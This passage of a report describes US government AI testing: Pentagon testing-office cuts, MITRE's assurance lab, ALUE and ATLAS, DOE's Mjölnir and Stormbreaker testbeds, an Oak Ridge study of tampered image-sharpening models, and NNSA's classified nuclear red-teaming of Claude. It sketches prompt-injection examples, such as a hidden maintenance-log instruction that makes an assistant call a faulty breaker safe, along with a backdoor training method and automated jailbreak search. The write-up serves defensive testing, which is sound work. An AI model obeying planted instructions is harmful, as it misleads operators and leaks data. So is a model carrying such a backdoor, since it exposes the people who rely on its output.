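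Cyber assessment returned to nearly its former size, but land warfare stayed at about a quarter of its own. The reorganization also closed a directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The published staffing figures don't count AI specialists separately, so they don't show how much of its ability to judge AI the office kept.

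The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years in which it had stayed between 237 and 266. The staff cuts can't explain the whole drop, because GAO found that some programs had finished testing, some had merged, the department had canceled others, and the office had decided that still others no longer needed its oversight.

The remaining action officers, who each follow particular weapons programs, told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost senior colleagues who could help them get answers. The office's deputy directors had been roughly equal in rank to two-star generals when dealing with the military services. After the reorganization, lower-ranking action officers did the deputies' work as well as their own.

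GAO reports that the stoppage also disrupted the testing office's access to the department's raw test results for about two months, because the institute manages the database that holds them. The office had to wait a similar period, 60 days, before requesting contractors again. During the disruption, action officers needed the old results as they tried to take over programs from colleagues who had left.

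By June 2026 some of the institute's work had resumed. The testing office was again relying on the institute's database, and GAO described the institute's center as a current provider of analysis to the office. There appears to be no public list of the analytical tasks that resumed, so nobody outside the department and the institute can say whether any concerned AI.

Ending the institute's tasks took about a week, and the decision didn't depend on how well it had done them. Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the institute or criticize any study. The institute kept its wider contract and its status as an FFRDC, so the slow, careful procedure for dropping a center didn't apply. A work sponsor's superiors can end all the independent analysis a center does for one office without dropping the center.

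There is no evidence that the department altered a finding. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a weapon that had. Analysts who saw their colleagues' work end in a week may write more cautiously about the next program, but GAO's published findings don't address this.

### The department's reasons and the replies

Hegseth gave three main reasons in his memo: some of the office's work was redundant, nonessential and beyond what the law required; this work slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops; and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office's budget was about $377 million, according to CBS, so the order was meant to cut most of its spending. The department said separately that the decision would return the office to the oversight role Congress had intended and place more trust in the military services.

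The argument about duplication has some merit, because the services have their own testing organizations. William LaPlante, who ran the department's purchasing under President Biden, replied that program managers and manufacturers might not admit that they had tested a system badly. He also doubted that the Air Force's test center had enough influence to get problems fixed. He said the department would need experts like the institute's even more as it bought more AI and complicated software, and that such experts were hard to find.

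Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that the office would fail at its mission. He suggested that the department wanted to field new weapons, such as the Golden Dome missile defense system, very quickly. Robert Behler, who directed the office in the first Trump administration, thought that 30 people could not do all the work the law required.

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, was more sympathetic to the department. He said that the office's scope had grown over the years, that its oversight was burdensome, and that scaling it back might make some sense. But he also praised the contractors' skills and said that Congress saw the office as an honest broker. His view is probably the most useful of these, since he had run programs under the office's scrutiny and had reason to resent it. His comments support shrinking the office more than they support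 ending every contractor's work at once and deciding later which tasks to bring back.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision "reckless and damaging." The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, questioned whether the decision was wise and said it would amount to reversing congressional policy.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that October (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They said the department had told Warren on August 5 that the office oversaw 251 programs, and that two days later the office posted a list with 94 fewer. They also complained that the department had refused to give Congress any analysis behind the cuts. Their letter cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for placing Golden Dome under the office's oversight. If those reports are right, the department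 punished its testers for doing their job, but the letter offers no other evidence of retaliation, and the memo gives different reasons for the cuts.

Congress told the office to report on the reorganization's effects within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending law, but the office hadn't done so by May 2026, according to Military Times. In June it was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry. A second letter, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), says the department acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review behind the order. The letter also objects to the removal of the office's annual reports from its website.

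Quade gave a different account in the latest of those reports, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the testing office (DOT&E), writing that the office had kept its objectivity and independence and would go on working with FFRDCs and national laboratories, including on ways to test AI. Hegseth appointed Quade acting director in the same memo that cut the office, so Quade's statement is not strong evidence of the office's independence, although GAO's findings don't contradict the claim.

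Congress has since tried to protect the office's funding. Section 904 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough each year for the office to carry out its legal duties, including resources for FFRDC contracts, according to the 2026 letter. The signers argue that GAO's audit shows the department is not meeting this requirement. The requirement would make it harder to leave the office permanently without outside analysts, but it doesn't obviously stop a secretary from ending particular tasks mid-year.

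GAO made no formal recommendations but raised several questions for lawmakers. One concerns a fast-track route for buying and fielding new systems, which falls outside the office's formal mandate. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track programs, but by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110. Its action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid realistic testing.

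GAO also asked whether the department should have its own database of test results, so that it no longer depends on the institute's. A government database would let the testing office keep working if the institute's contract stopped again. It would also remove one of the few practical drawbacks the department faced when it ended the institute's work in 2025, making it easier to end the work again.

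## AI assurance work at MITRE and other engineering centers

By early 2024, MITRE had worked on AI for about ten years, and its engineers were getting frequent requests for "one-off" assessments of AI systems. That March, MITRE opened the AI Assurance and Discovery Lab at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia, to handle these requests in a standard way. The lab can take 50 people in person and 4,000 remotely (Stars and Stripes, 2024). Miles Thompson, who headed the lab, said in FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks* that MITRE would now offer assessments as a service.

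The lab has two rooms where researchers can watch people use an AI system in a simulated job, and a closed computing environment for trying out applications built on language models. It can also use MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, a cluster of 248 Nvidia H100 chips. According to MITRE's announcement of the purchase, agencies get access to the sandbox through their existing contracts with MITRE's six FFRDCs.

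### What happens to a system brought to the lab

An agency can bring MITRE an idea, a prototype or a system already in use, according to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*. The agency must also specify the task the system will do, because MITRE considers it neither useful nor feasible to assure AI in general. The assurance process has four steps: discovering what could go wrong in that task, ranking the risks, evaluating them, and managing them.

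The case MITRE describes most fully is a hospital robot that finds a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. MITRE bought the robot and wrote its software, so the case demonstrates the process but isn't an independent test.

In the discovery step, the team writes down what the system is for, whom it affects, how people might misuse it and what has gone wrong with similar systems. It then turns the results into testable requirements. With the robot, this step showed that patients and clinicians might reject it if it wasted their time, a concern that an ordinary safety check might have missed.

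The team then estimated how likely and severe each harm was. Two hazards stood out. The robot could mistake one patient for another, which might lead to the wrong treatment, or it could get lost and delay care.

Evaluation can range from showing users a paper mock-up to measuring failure rates in a sandbox with real or synthetic data. Thompson said the rigor depends on the stakes, which are low for film recommendations and very high for air traffic control. MITRE tested the robot's software offline and in simulation, then tested the robot itself, including with human participants.

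To manage the two main hazards, the team added a second system for locating the robot and several ways of confirming a patient's identity, such as a wristband, a name and a date of birth. The extra checks help most when they fail independently. If three checks each wrongly accepted one patient in 100, and their errors were unrelated, all three would fail together about once in a million times. The real risk might be much higher, because a clerical error that put one patient's details on another's wristband and chart could make several checks fail at once. When the team repeated the process on the completed robot, it listed 58 risks, and its tests indicated that the design controlled them adequately.

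All of this goes into an assurance plan, which describes the system and its risks, names the people responsible for each check, and sets rules for monitoring the system once it is in use. The plan also lists the changes that should trigger a new assessment. MITRE wrote such rules for the robot but didn't apply them during the pilot, so its most detailed case provides no evidence on whether the monitoring works.

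The agency receives the plan and a statement of how much assurance each system function has reached. It can also stop after the first step and keep the report on what needs checking. It may then buy the system, send it back to the vendor, restrict its use or accept the remaining risk.

MITRE's model of a government purchase also gives the buying office a lot of control. The office would be responsible for creating the assurance plan and would choose the system's independent testers. An office in a hurry could pick a tester or a level of rigor to suit its schedule, and there is no common standard against which to check its choices. Ward, Stanley and colleagues count more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance in *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* but find no standardized approach.

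### A benchmark for aviation language

MITRE's work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) includes a set of tests for language models that outsiders can inspect in more detail. The FAA sponsors MITRE's aviation center, and the two introduced the tests, called the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE), in September 2025. The table, drawn from MITRE's *ALUE*, shows the four kinds of task in the public software.

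| Task | What the model does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answers questions such as those in an aviation knowledge exam | Share of correct answers |
| Extraction | Copies an exact detail from a document, such as an aircraft's tail number | Exact match, and overlap with the right answer |
| Summarization | Condenses an account of an aviation event | Share of claims that are correct, and share of important claims included |
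| Answering from documents | Finds relevant passages in a collection and answers from them | Whether it found the right passages, and whether the answer is correct |

Eugene Mangortey and three colleagues introduced the benchmark in a conference paper that also covers identifying hazards, judging sentiment and labeling parts of air traffic control messages.

Summaries are the hardest of these to score, because two good summaries can use different words. ALUE has a second language model, the judge, break a summary into separate claims and check them. Suppose an incident account contains eight important facts, and a model's summary makes five claims, four of which match those facts. Its precision is 4/5, or 80%, and its recall is 4/8, or 50%. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

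F1 = 2 × (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

In this simple form, the score weights all claims equally. A summary with the wrong runway would score the same as one with the wrong time of day, though the runway would matter much more to a controller.

The judge model can also make mistakes. Some of ALUE's sample commands use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, both to write and to judge the answers. A model may miss the kinds of errors it makes itself. The documentation recommends a separate judge to reduce bias, but the user chooses whether to use one.

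The software works with OpenAI's models and with open models that an organization runs on its own computers. Neither the repository nor the announcement gives scores for individual models, so an airline choosing between two products would have to run the tests itself. The paper's abstract reports that structured prompts and worked examples significantly improved performance. Without them, general-purpose models struggled with aviation tasks and often gave long or badly organized answers.

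Some of that difficulty may be due to format. If the correct answer is "N12345" and a model writes "The tail number is N12345," an exact-match test marks it wrong. An agency should test a model with the prompts its staff will use, because other prompts could produce a much higher or lower score. The paper dates from July 2025, and newer models may need less help.

ALUE doesn't yet test whether a model can read airspace boundaries on a chart or look up flap and thrust settings in an aircraft manual. MITRE (2025) planned to add both tests. *Pre-Flight* (2026) introduces another aviation benchmark and describes ALUE as covering the airspace system and air traffic management. Its own questions are meant to cover operational knowledge that commercial users need.

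Anyone can download ALUE, so outsiders can find faults in its method, which they can rarely do with an FFRDC's reports to its sponsor. ALUE is also easy for a sponsor to publish because it tests models in general and does not judge any system the FAA uses. But its public questions, unlike DualChem's secret ones, can end up in a model's training data.

### ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks

ALUE measures how well a model performs a task when nobody is interfering with it. MITRE also maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a catalog of deliberate attacks on AI systems. MITRE started it with Microsoft in 2020 under another name and relaunched it in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal) and technique (the way of reaching it). The May 27, 2026 release lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a copy of MITRE's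 data file.

If an agency asks for a test of a chatbot that answers staff questions from internal files, a tester could use ATLAS to plan the attack, starting from what an outsider can reach. One obvious route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the chatbot will read. The tester might plant a document containing an instruction to include confidential personnel details in the chatbot's next answer. MITRE's Caldera software can automate some ATLAS techniques. The tester then reports the result to the agency's security staff, who can look up defenses in ATLAS, apply one and have the tester repeat the attack.

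MITRE and its partners have begun to write reusable scripts for such tests. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, and testers can swap in a different model. That would make it easier to repeat a test after a vendor's update.

ATLAS helps testers choose which attack techniques to try, since they rarely have time to try them all. Since September 2025, each technique has had a label showing how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible," for instance, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The catalogue can also show which techniques attackers depend on, and blocking one of those could stop several attacks. MITRE (2026) looked for recurring techniques by mapping incidents involving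 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts without continuous human oversight.

Companies supply much of the material. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 of them, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for their part in a project that helped add more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. These companies see attacks no government laboratory would see, but a vendor has little reason to disclose embarrassing weaknesses in its own products.

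ATLAS covers attacks that someone has already tried or demonstrated, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that misstates a rule without an attacker's involvement. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) says that finding and fixing a system's faults makes it "safer" in the areas the testers examined, but not safe in general.

### Methods for military systems, and few results

MITRE also writes testing methods for the Defense Department. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) presents a way to score how trustworthy an AI-enabled system is, so that testers can decide what further testing it needs. MITRE did this work for the office that oversees developmental testing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and Teague, 2025) bases assurance on claims that the developer or tester must support with evidence, such as a claim that a drone's software recognizes trucks in rain.

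Kapusta works for MITRE, while Jin and Teague worked for the department's AI office. The collaboration probably made the framework more practical, but it also meant that an office that promotes AI in the department helped define what counts as enough evidence. The department's security reviewers had to clear the paper before publication. A report on faults in a military system would presumably face at least as strict a review.

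The Software Engineering Institute's recent public work is likewise mostly about how to test. In 2023 it launched a center with the Defense Department to study calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as its reliability warrants. For example, an operator whose target-recognition software is right 95% of the time at noon and 70% at dusk should check it more often at dusk. No established standards for measuring this kind of trust existed when the center began, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. In April 2025 four of its researchers published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, as *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) records. The guidebook covers both the operator's trust and the weapon's performance.

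*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialized form of the red teaming long practiced in cybersecurity, and that testers should therefore simulate a real adversary attacking a whole working system. According to OODA Loop's *Charting the Evolution of AI Red-Teaming Through a Cybersecurity Lens*, the institute found current AI red teaming weak at identifying potential attackers, providing tools and judging how much damage an attack would do. For example, if a tester gets a model to produce a forbidden sentence, the agency still needs to know whether an attacker could use it.

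MIT Lincoln Laboratory appears to have published no results from tests of AI models in 2025 or 2026, although it does work on the subject. Its *RAAINS26 Agenda* (2026), for a workshop held that March, includes a track on "Trusted and Assured AI" with a top-secret session. Any results may therefore be classified, or the laboratory may have concentrated on building systems, but there isn't enough public information to tell which.

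### Whole systems more than frontier models

These centers mainly test systems built on AI models, including frontier models, and seldom test the frontier models themselves. MITRE reasons that the general risks of a general-purpose model may already be well understood, while its risks in a particular mission are not. MITRE's tools for language models focus on applications that connect a model to documents or databases, or let it take actions. ALUE tests models directly, but it measures their skill with aviation language rather than dangerous abilities.

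The main exception concerns cyberattacks. In February 2025 Michael Kouremetis, Marissa Dotter and six colleagues, as listed in *CritBench* (2026), published OCCULT, a method for measuring how much a language model could help with offensive cyber operations. Dotter also co-wrote MITRE's account of ATLAS. OCCULT uses realistic scenarios instead of hacking puzzles that a model either solves or fails. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), its three benchmarks gave preliminary evidence of a significant advance in AI-enabled cyber threats. The models it covered are now nearly two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

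Agencies are often right to test the whole system, because a strong model can do badly in an application that retrieves the wrong files, and a weaker one can be adequate for a narrow job if a person checks its work. But the government can't learn from such a test whether a new model would help someone make a weapon, and the work described here gives no reason to assume that MITRE could take over that kind of testing without new staff and access.

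### MITRE's claim to objectivity

When the lab opened, MITRE senior vice president Cedric Sims promised agencies and companies "an objective, independent analysis" to complement and validate their own testing. MITRE's case rests partly on its lack of products and shareholders, and partly on its work for many agencies at once, which means an engineer who has seen an identity-checking system fail at one agency can warn another.

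The best public evidence for the claim is MITRE's test of a microscope that uses AI to highlight possible cancer cells. A company had built the microscope to make diagnosis faster and more accurate. MITRE wrote software that changed the focus and lighting of the images, distorted their color and darkened their edges, as might happen in a busy clinic. These changes caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE (2024) says it gave the company a report on the risks and suggested refining the technology before any clinical use.

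MITRE made part of this unwelcome finding public, but it doesn't name the company or whoever paid for the test, and it gives no error rates. A hospital considering such a microscope couldn't tell whether it was the one MITRE had tested.

A MITRE team studying identity checks found that face verification worked better for some demographic groups than for others and that document checks were vulnerable to falsified data. MITRE's summary of the work doesn't identify the systems or any agencies using them.

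The lab appears to have published no unfavorable finding about a named sponsor's system. MITRE's pilots also included a policy search tool and a program that recommends courses of action. Both sound like systems a government agency would use, but MITRE has published no separate results for either. It does say that in one pilot, which it doesn't name, the designers' poor use of expert knowledge limited the validity of the system's outputs. The lab may well send agencies blunt reports in private, but outsiders cannot count them or check whether the agencies acted on them.

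The lab's goals of reducing the risks of deploying AI and increasing its adoption are also in some tension. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, warned at the lab's opening against getting so "tangled up in security" that it became hard to weigh risk against opportunity. Agencies need advice on both, and refusing a useful system can do harm. But a laboratory that measures its success partly by adoption has a reason to look for grounds to approve a system, and its sponsors often want it approved too.

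In March 2024, MITRE said that agencies, "and soon private companies," could bring systems to the lab (MITRE, 2024). Work for companies could improve the lab's tests of government systems, because its staff would see more products and see them earlier. A company might also fix a fault before any agency bought the product.

If the company pays for the assessment, however, MITRE has a conflict of interest, as any center does when it tests its own customer's product. The rule against competing with industry doesn't prevent this, since a paid assessment needn't involve competing for a federal contract. A favorable assessment could help the company sell to an agency that also relies on MITRE for advice, while the company might not release an unfavorable one. Agencies could reduce this risk by asking MITRE to disclose its paying clients.

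## National-laboratory testbeds for AI in energy and infrastructure

An electric utility might use AI to forecast demand, spot failing equipment or advise the staff who balance the grid. It can't safely test on its own network whether an attacker could fool the model, because a bad forecast could overload a line. The Energy Department (DOE) therefore pays some of its national laboratories to build testbeds, which are controlled computing environments where people can attack, measure and compare models. In 2026 it announced two for the energy industry, both developed with Lawrence Livermore.

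### What a testbed adds to a benchmark

A simple benchmark, in which a tester sends a model a fixed set of questions and counts the right answers, is inexpensive, easy to repeat and can be run by anyone with a laptop, but wrong answers have no consequences. In a testbed, the model can work with a simulated grid, so a tester can see whether a false sensor reading only spoils a forecast or leads the model to disconnect a healthy line. The tester can record the attack and repeat it on another model, or on the same model after an update. A secure testbed can also hold network maps and fault records that a utility would never put in a public benchmark.

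Some testbeds include real equipment. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is taking part in a project that develops AI to detect attacks on inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The project's plans include a "hardware-in-the-loop" testbed, according to NLR. In such a testbed, a physical device exchanges signals with a simulated grid and responds with delays and quirks that a software-only test might miss. NLR also attacks the project's AI models in a facility called the ARIES Cyber Range. The engineering company Siemens is a partner in the project, so the testers are working with a company that may have a commercial interest.

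The Department of Energy (DOE) also has general AI testbeds at seven laboratories. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, and much of the work done on them is testing new chips. Several other agencies use them, including for red teaming. DOE calls the testbeds a "neutral platform" that can hold sensitive data. It keeps systems for open science, controlled unclassified information and classified data, and weapons-related tests need the classified systems. Outside researchers can use some of the testbeds through the host laboratory and others through joint projects. DOE says it publishes its research whenever possible, but its description of the testbeds includes no red-teaming results for any model.

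### Mjölnir, step by step

The department's cybersecurity and emergency office, CESER, launched the Mjölnir testbed with Livermore on April 14, 2026. It tests models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. According to DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and run attacks on it themselves.

The department hasn't published a list of the attacks, but research on power systems suggests what they could involve. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) explains that an attacker can change a model's prediction by altering a grid's measurements slightly, in ways that are hard to distinguish from genuine readings. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) shows that a tester can find harmful inputs systematically. It tests a neural network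 that estimates how power flows through a small test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The search left customers' demand unchanged, and an attacker who could also alter demand would probably cause larger errors. The method hasn't yet been tried on larger networks.

Mjölnir then estimates how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. The department hasn't published its formulas for these either. One common measure of manipulation is the attack success rate. For image models, *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the percentage of altered images that the model misclassifies. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) instead expresses a grid-control system's performance under disturbance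 as a percentage of its normal performance. A system that normally kept a simulated grid running for eight hours but managed only six under attack would score 75%.

Leakage needs a different measure. A tester could take 100 customer records, half of them from the model's training data, and count how many an attacker can correctly sort into training and non-training records by querying the model. Guessing would get about 50 right, so a score of 80 would mean that the model reveals something about its training data.

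In the last step, users compare models, and the department promises to show them which is most robust "and by what margin," but there may not be a single winner. Here are invented figures for two models that forecast demand.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, no attack | 2% | 3% |
| Average error, under attack | 12% | 5% |
| Training records the attacker identifies (50% is chance) | 52% | 71% |

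A is more accurate under normal conditions. B holds up better under attack but leaks more of its training data, so a utility might choose B if it trains its model on public weather data, but might not if it uses household meter readings.

The department has not published any Mjölnir scores or named any model tested there. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* takes its description of the platform from the department's announcement, so there is little outside evidence of how well Mjölnir works.

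### What Stormbreaker adds

On July 16, 2026, the same office and laboratory announced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and agents (AI systems that take actions with software tools). It tests them in simulated power systems and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. One danger is prompt injection. For example, an instruction hidden in a maintenance log could lead an assistant to tell an operator that a faulty breaker was safe.

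An agent's performance depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings as well as the underlying model. Ordinary benchmarks change only the model, according to DOE's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), so they can fail to show how a system will perform in use. Stormbreaker has two main methods for dealing with this.

In "configuration transfer," the tester changes one or more parts of the setup and measures the effect. Suppose an agent finds the cause of 18 out of 20 simulated faults when it can query a model of the grid, but only 9 when it has only alarm messages to work from. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90%, but a utility whose control room lacks such a model should expect closer to 45%.

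In "limit discovery," the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails. An agent might cope with one failed line, then two, and start giving dangerous advice at three. Knowing that limit is more useful to an operator than a pass mark, because it indicates when staff should stop relying on the agent. The limit applies only to the kind of difficulty the tester increased, so an agent that handles two failed lines could still fail with one failed line and a false sensor reading.

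Operators can also use Stormbreaker to test how much an AI system would help someone attack a grid, as MITRE's OCCULT does for cyberattacks in general. The department has good reason to keep some findings secret, because a detailed account of how an agent opened breakers in a simulated substation would help attackers as well as defenders. Average scores would reveal much less, but the department has not published those for Stormbreaker either.

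### An Oak Ridge experiment with tampered models

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) has published more of its results. Its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research looks for weaknesses in AI models and in the hardware, software, data and human procedures around them, according to ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, studied models that sharpen blurry images before a second model, the classifier, identifies what is in them. They considered an attacker who can tamper with the sharpening model before anyone installs it, for instance through a compromised download site, but can't alter the images afterward. The attacker wants the classifier to mistake warplanes for tractor trailers and classify everything else correctly.

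The team retrained three sharpening models to minimize a combined penalty:

total loss = classification loss + λ × picture loss

The classification loss is low when the classifier labels a warplane "tractor trailer" and labels other images correctly. The picture loss is low when the sharpened image closely matches the original. A smaller λ puts more weight on the attack and less on picture quality. For comparison, the team also retrained a copy of each model using only the picture loss.

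The table shows how often the classifier mistook a warplane for a tractor trailer. The team used one classifier with 5 object classes and another with 20.

| Sharpening model | 5 classes, honest | 5 classes, tampered | 20 classes, honest | 20 classes, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 4% | 82% | 0% | 24% |
| EDSR | 4% | 68% | 0% | 14% |
| SwinIR | 4% | 80% | 0% | 26% |

With five classes, the classifier still identified at least 97% of the other images correctly. The tampered SwinIR model's pictures scored about as well as the untampered copy's on standard quality measures, so a buyer who checked only the pictures would probably have accepted the tampered model.

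With 20 classes, the pictures were visibly worse, and the classifier put many of the misidentified warplanes in classes other than the one the attacker wanted. The attack still hid warplanes fairly well, raising the share that the classifier misidentified from 10% to 60% with SwinIR.

Each test used only 50 warplane images, so a single image changes a result by two percentage points, which is too little to explain a rise from 4% to 80%. A more serious limit is that the team tried only one type of classifier and one pair of classes, and tested no defenses. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) is a follow-up on detecting tampered models.

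The experiment shows why anyone using a testbed such as Mjölnir needs to test AI models together if they are used together. For example, a utility might inspect its power lines with drones, using one model to sharpen the photographs and another to look for damage. If it uploads only the damage detector, no attack on that model will reveal that someone has tampered with the sharpener.

Oak Ridge's internal research program funded the follow-up and Lantern, a tool for designing attacks. Internal funding helps with the problem of sponsors choosing the questions, because it lets the laboratory look for weaknesses that no outside agency has asked about.

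### What a good score can support

A testbed can show which of two models better withstands a set of attacks by running the same attacks on both, at the same strength and on the same data. The result can help a utility choose between two products, but it doesn't show that the better one is safe, since real attackers can use methods that weren't in the test.

In *AI ATAC 1*, an Oak Ridge study, Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested eight commercial malware detectors for the US Navy on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. They put each file on a fresh virtual computer, waited about 90 seconds, ran the file and waited again. On malware that was already public, detectors that look for known signatures did as well as or better than those based on machine learning. On previously unseen malware, the signature-based detectors caught only about 4% and the machine-learning detectors caught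 roughly ten times as much, a difference that a test limited to public malware would have missed.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's (ORNL) Photon software automates the search for attacks on AI models. It starts with attacks from the scientific literature, refines those that work and looks for new weaknesses until it can't make the model perform any worse. On the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer, it can try 60,000 "jailbreak" prompts an hour, which are meant to make a model do something its developer has restricted, according to ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. This finds more weaknesses than a fixed list of attacks would, but a person with a different idea may still find one that Photon missed. ORNL doesn't name the models it attacked or say how often they failed.

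Average scores can also mislead. If an attack works on 5% of 1,000 images, the model looks fairly robust, but the attacker has 50 images that work and may need only one. Young and colleagues therefore built Lantern, which lets a tester adjust an attack on a single image by hand, for example by changing only the bumper of a minivan so that a model classifies it as a sports car.

No testbed fully reproduces a live control room. During a storm, operators may face hundreds of alarms and follow bad advice they would have questioned on a quiet day. Experienced staff may also catch mistakes that would count as failures in a simulation. A testbed can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in practice. A utility could learn more by letting the AI make recommendations for several months while staff ran the grid as usual, then comparing the recommendations with the staff's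 decisions.

### Who sees a poor result, and what happens next

Utilities, grid operators, vendors, AI companies, laboratories and "other qualified organizations" may use Mjölnir. The department hasn't said publicly what makes an organization qualified or what a test costs. Organizations interested in Stormbreaker have to email the department.

Because users run the tests themselves, a vendor that uploads its own model can see the results before its customers do. This is useful if the vendor fixes the faults it finds. But the vendor could instead run only the attacks its model resists and advertise the score, and no published rule requires it to show a utility the rest. Livermore designs the tests independently, but the vendor chooses which tests to run and which results to report. A utility can protect itself by running the tests on its own account, or by requiring the vendor to hand over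 every result before the utility signs a contract.

The department hasn't attached any official consequence to a poor score, so a bad result matters only if a buyer sees it and takes it into account. The department doesn't require utilities to test a model on Mjölnir or Stormbreaker before using it, or to stop using one that does badly.

The Navy's malware test went further by ranking the products in a prize competition. Seven of the eight detectors caught only about half of the malicious files, although a commercial testing company had recently given 17 of 20 products a perfect score. But the competition's rules barred the laboratory from releasing specific information about the entries (*Assembling a Cyber Range*, 2022), so other buyers could not learn which products to avoid.

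CESER also has an interest in the success of some of the AI that utilities might test. Its AI-FORTS program, which handles inquiries about Stormbreaker, supports a Sandia tool called C2E2 that uses language models to help grid operators locate cyberattacks, according to DOE (2026). CESER has also funded four Sandia-led AI projects for energy security, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the wider department is paying for AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

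Sandia works on C2E2 while Livermore has the testbeds, which helps because neither laboratory would have to judge its own product. But CESER pays for both, and it could leave its own tools untested or keep a bad result private. It has published no Stormbreaker results for C2E2, which would be an obvious tool to test there.

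## Classified tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers

An engineer outside the government with a good grid simulator could repeat much of what a testbed like Mjölnir does, but almost nobody outside the government could repeat a test of whether an AI model can help design a nuclear weapon, because the tester must know the right answer, which is secret. The NNSA, whose laboratories hold those answers, therefore leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

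### Why a developer can't grade its own model

Suppose a model gives a user a number for one feature of a warhead. The right number could save a weapons program months of work, while a wrong one would waste its time. A physicist who has never seen weapons data might find either plausible. A developer that can't tell which it is may restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 stops the developer from looking up the answer. The act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the special materials that fuel them, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies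 them.

In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer with no clearance. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, and no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. On the government's reading of the act, a correct design detail that a language model pieced together from textbooks would probably be Restricted Data too.

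People can see such data only if they have the right level of security clearance and need to know it for their work. A company can hold it only with cleared staff and approved facilities. A developer could hire a retired weapons designer, but the designer couldn't lawfully write an answer key on the company's ordinary computers or explain the grades to uncleared colleagues. A government expert can't tell the developer whether an answer is right, because confirming a correct answer would reveal the secret.

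Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent of the "born secret" rule, and much of the relevant science is in ordinary journals. Developers can therefore do much of the testing for these dangers themselves, although governments classify some of what they know, such as intelligence on what particular groups are trying to make. Developers can do little conclusive testing for nuclear dangers on their own.

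### Inside a classified red-team exercise

The best-known exercise began in April 2024, when the NNSA started testing Anthropic's Claude models. Axios made it public that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, a month after President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

The testers first need the model on a secure government system, because their questions can be as secret as the answers. Asking about an obscure component, for example, shows that the component matters. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

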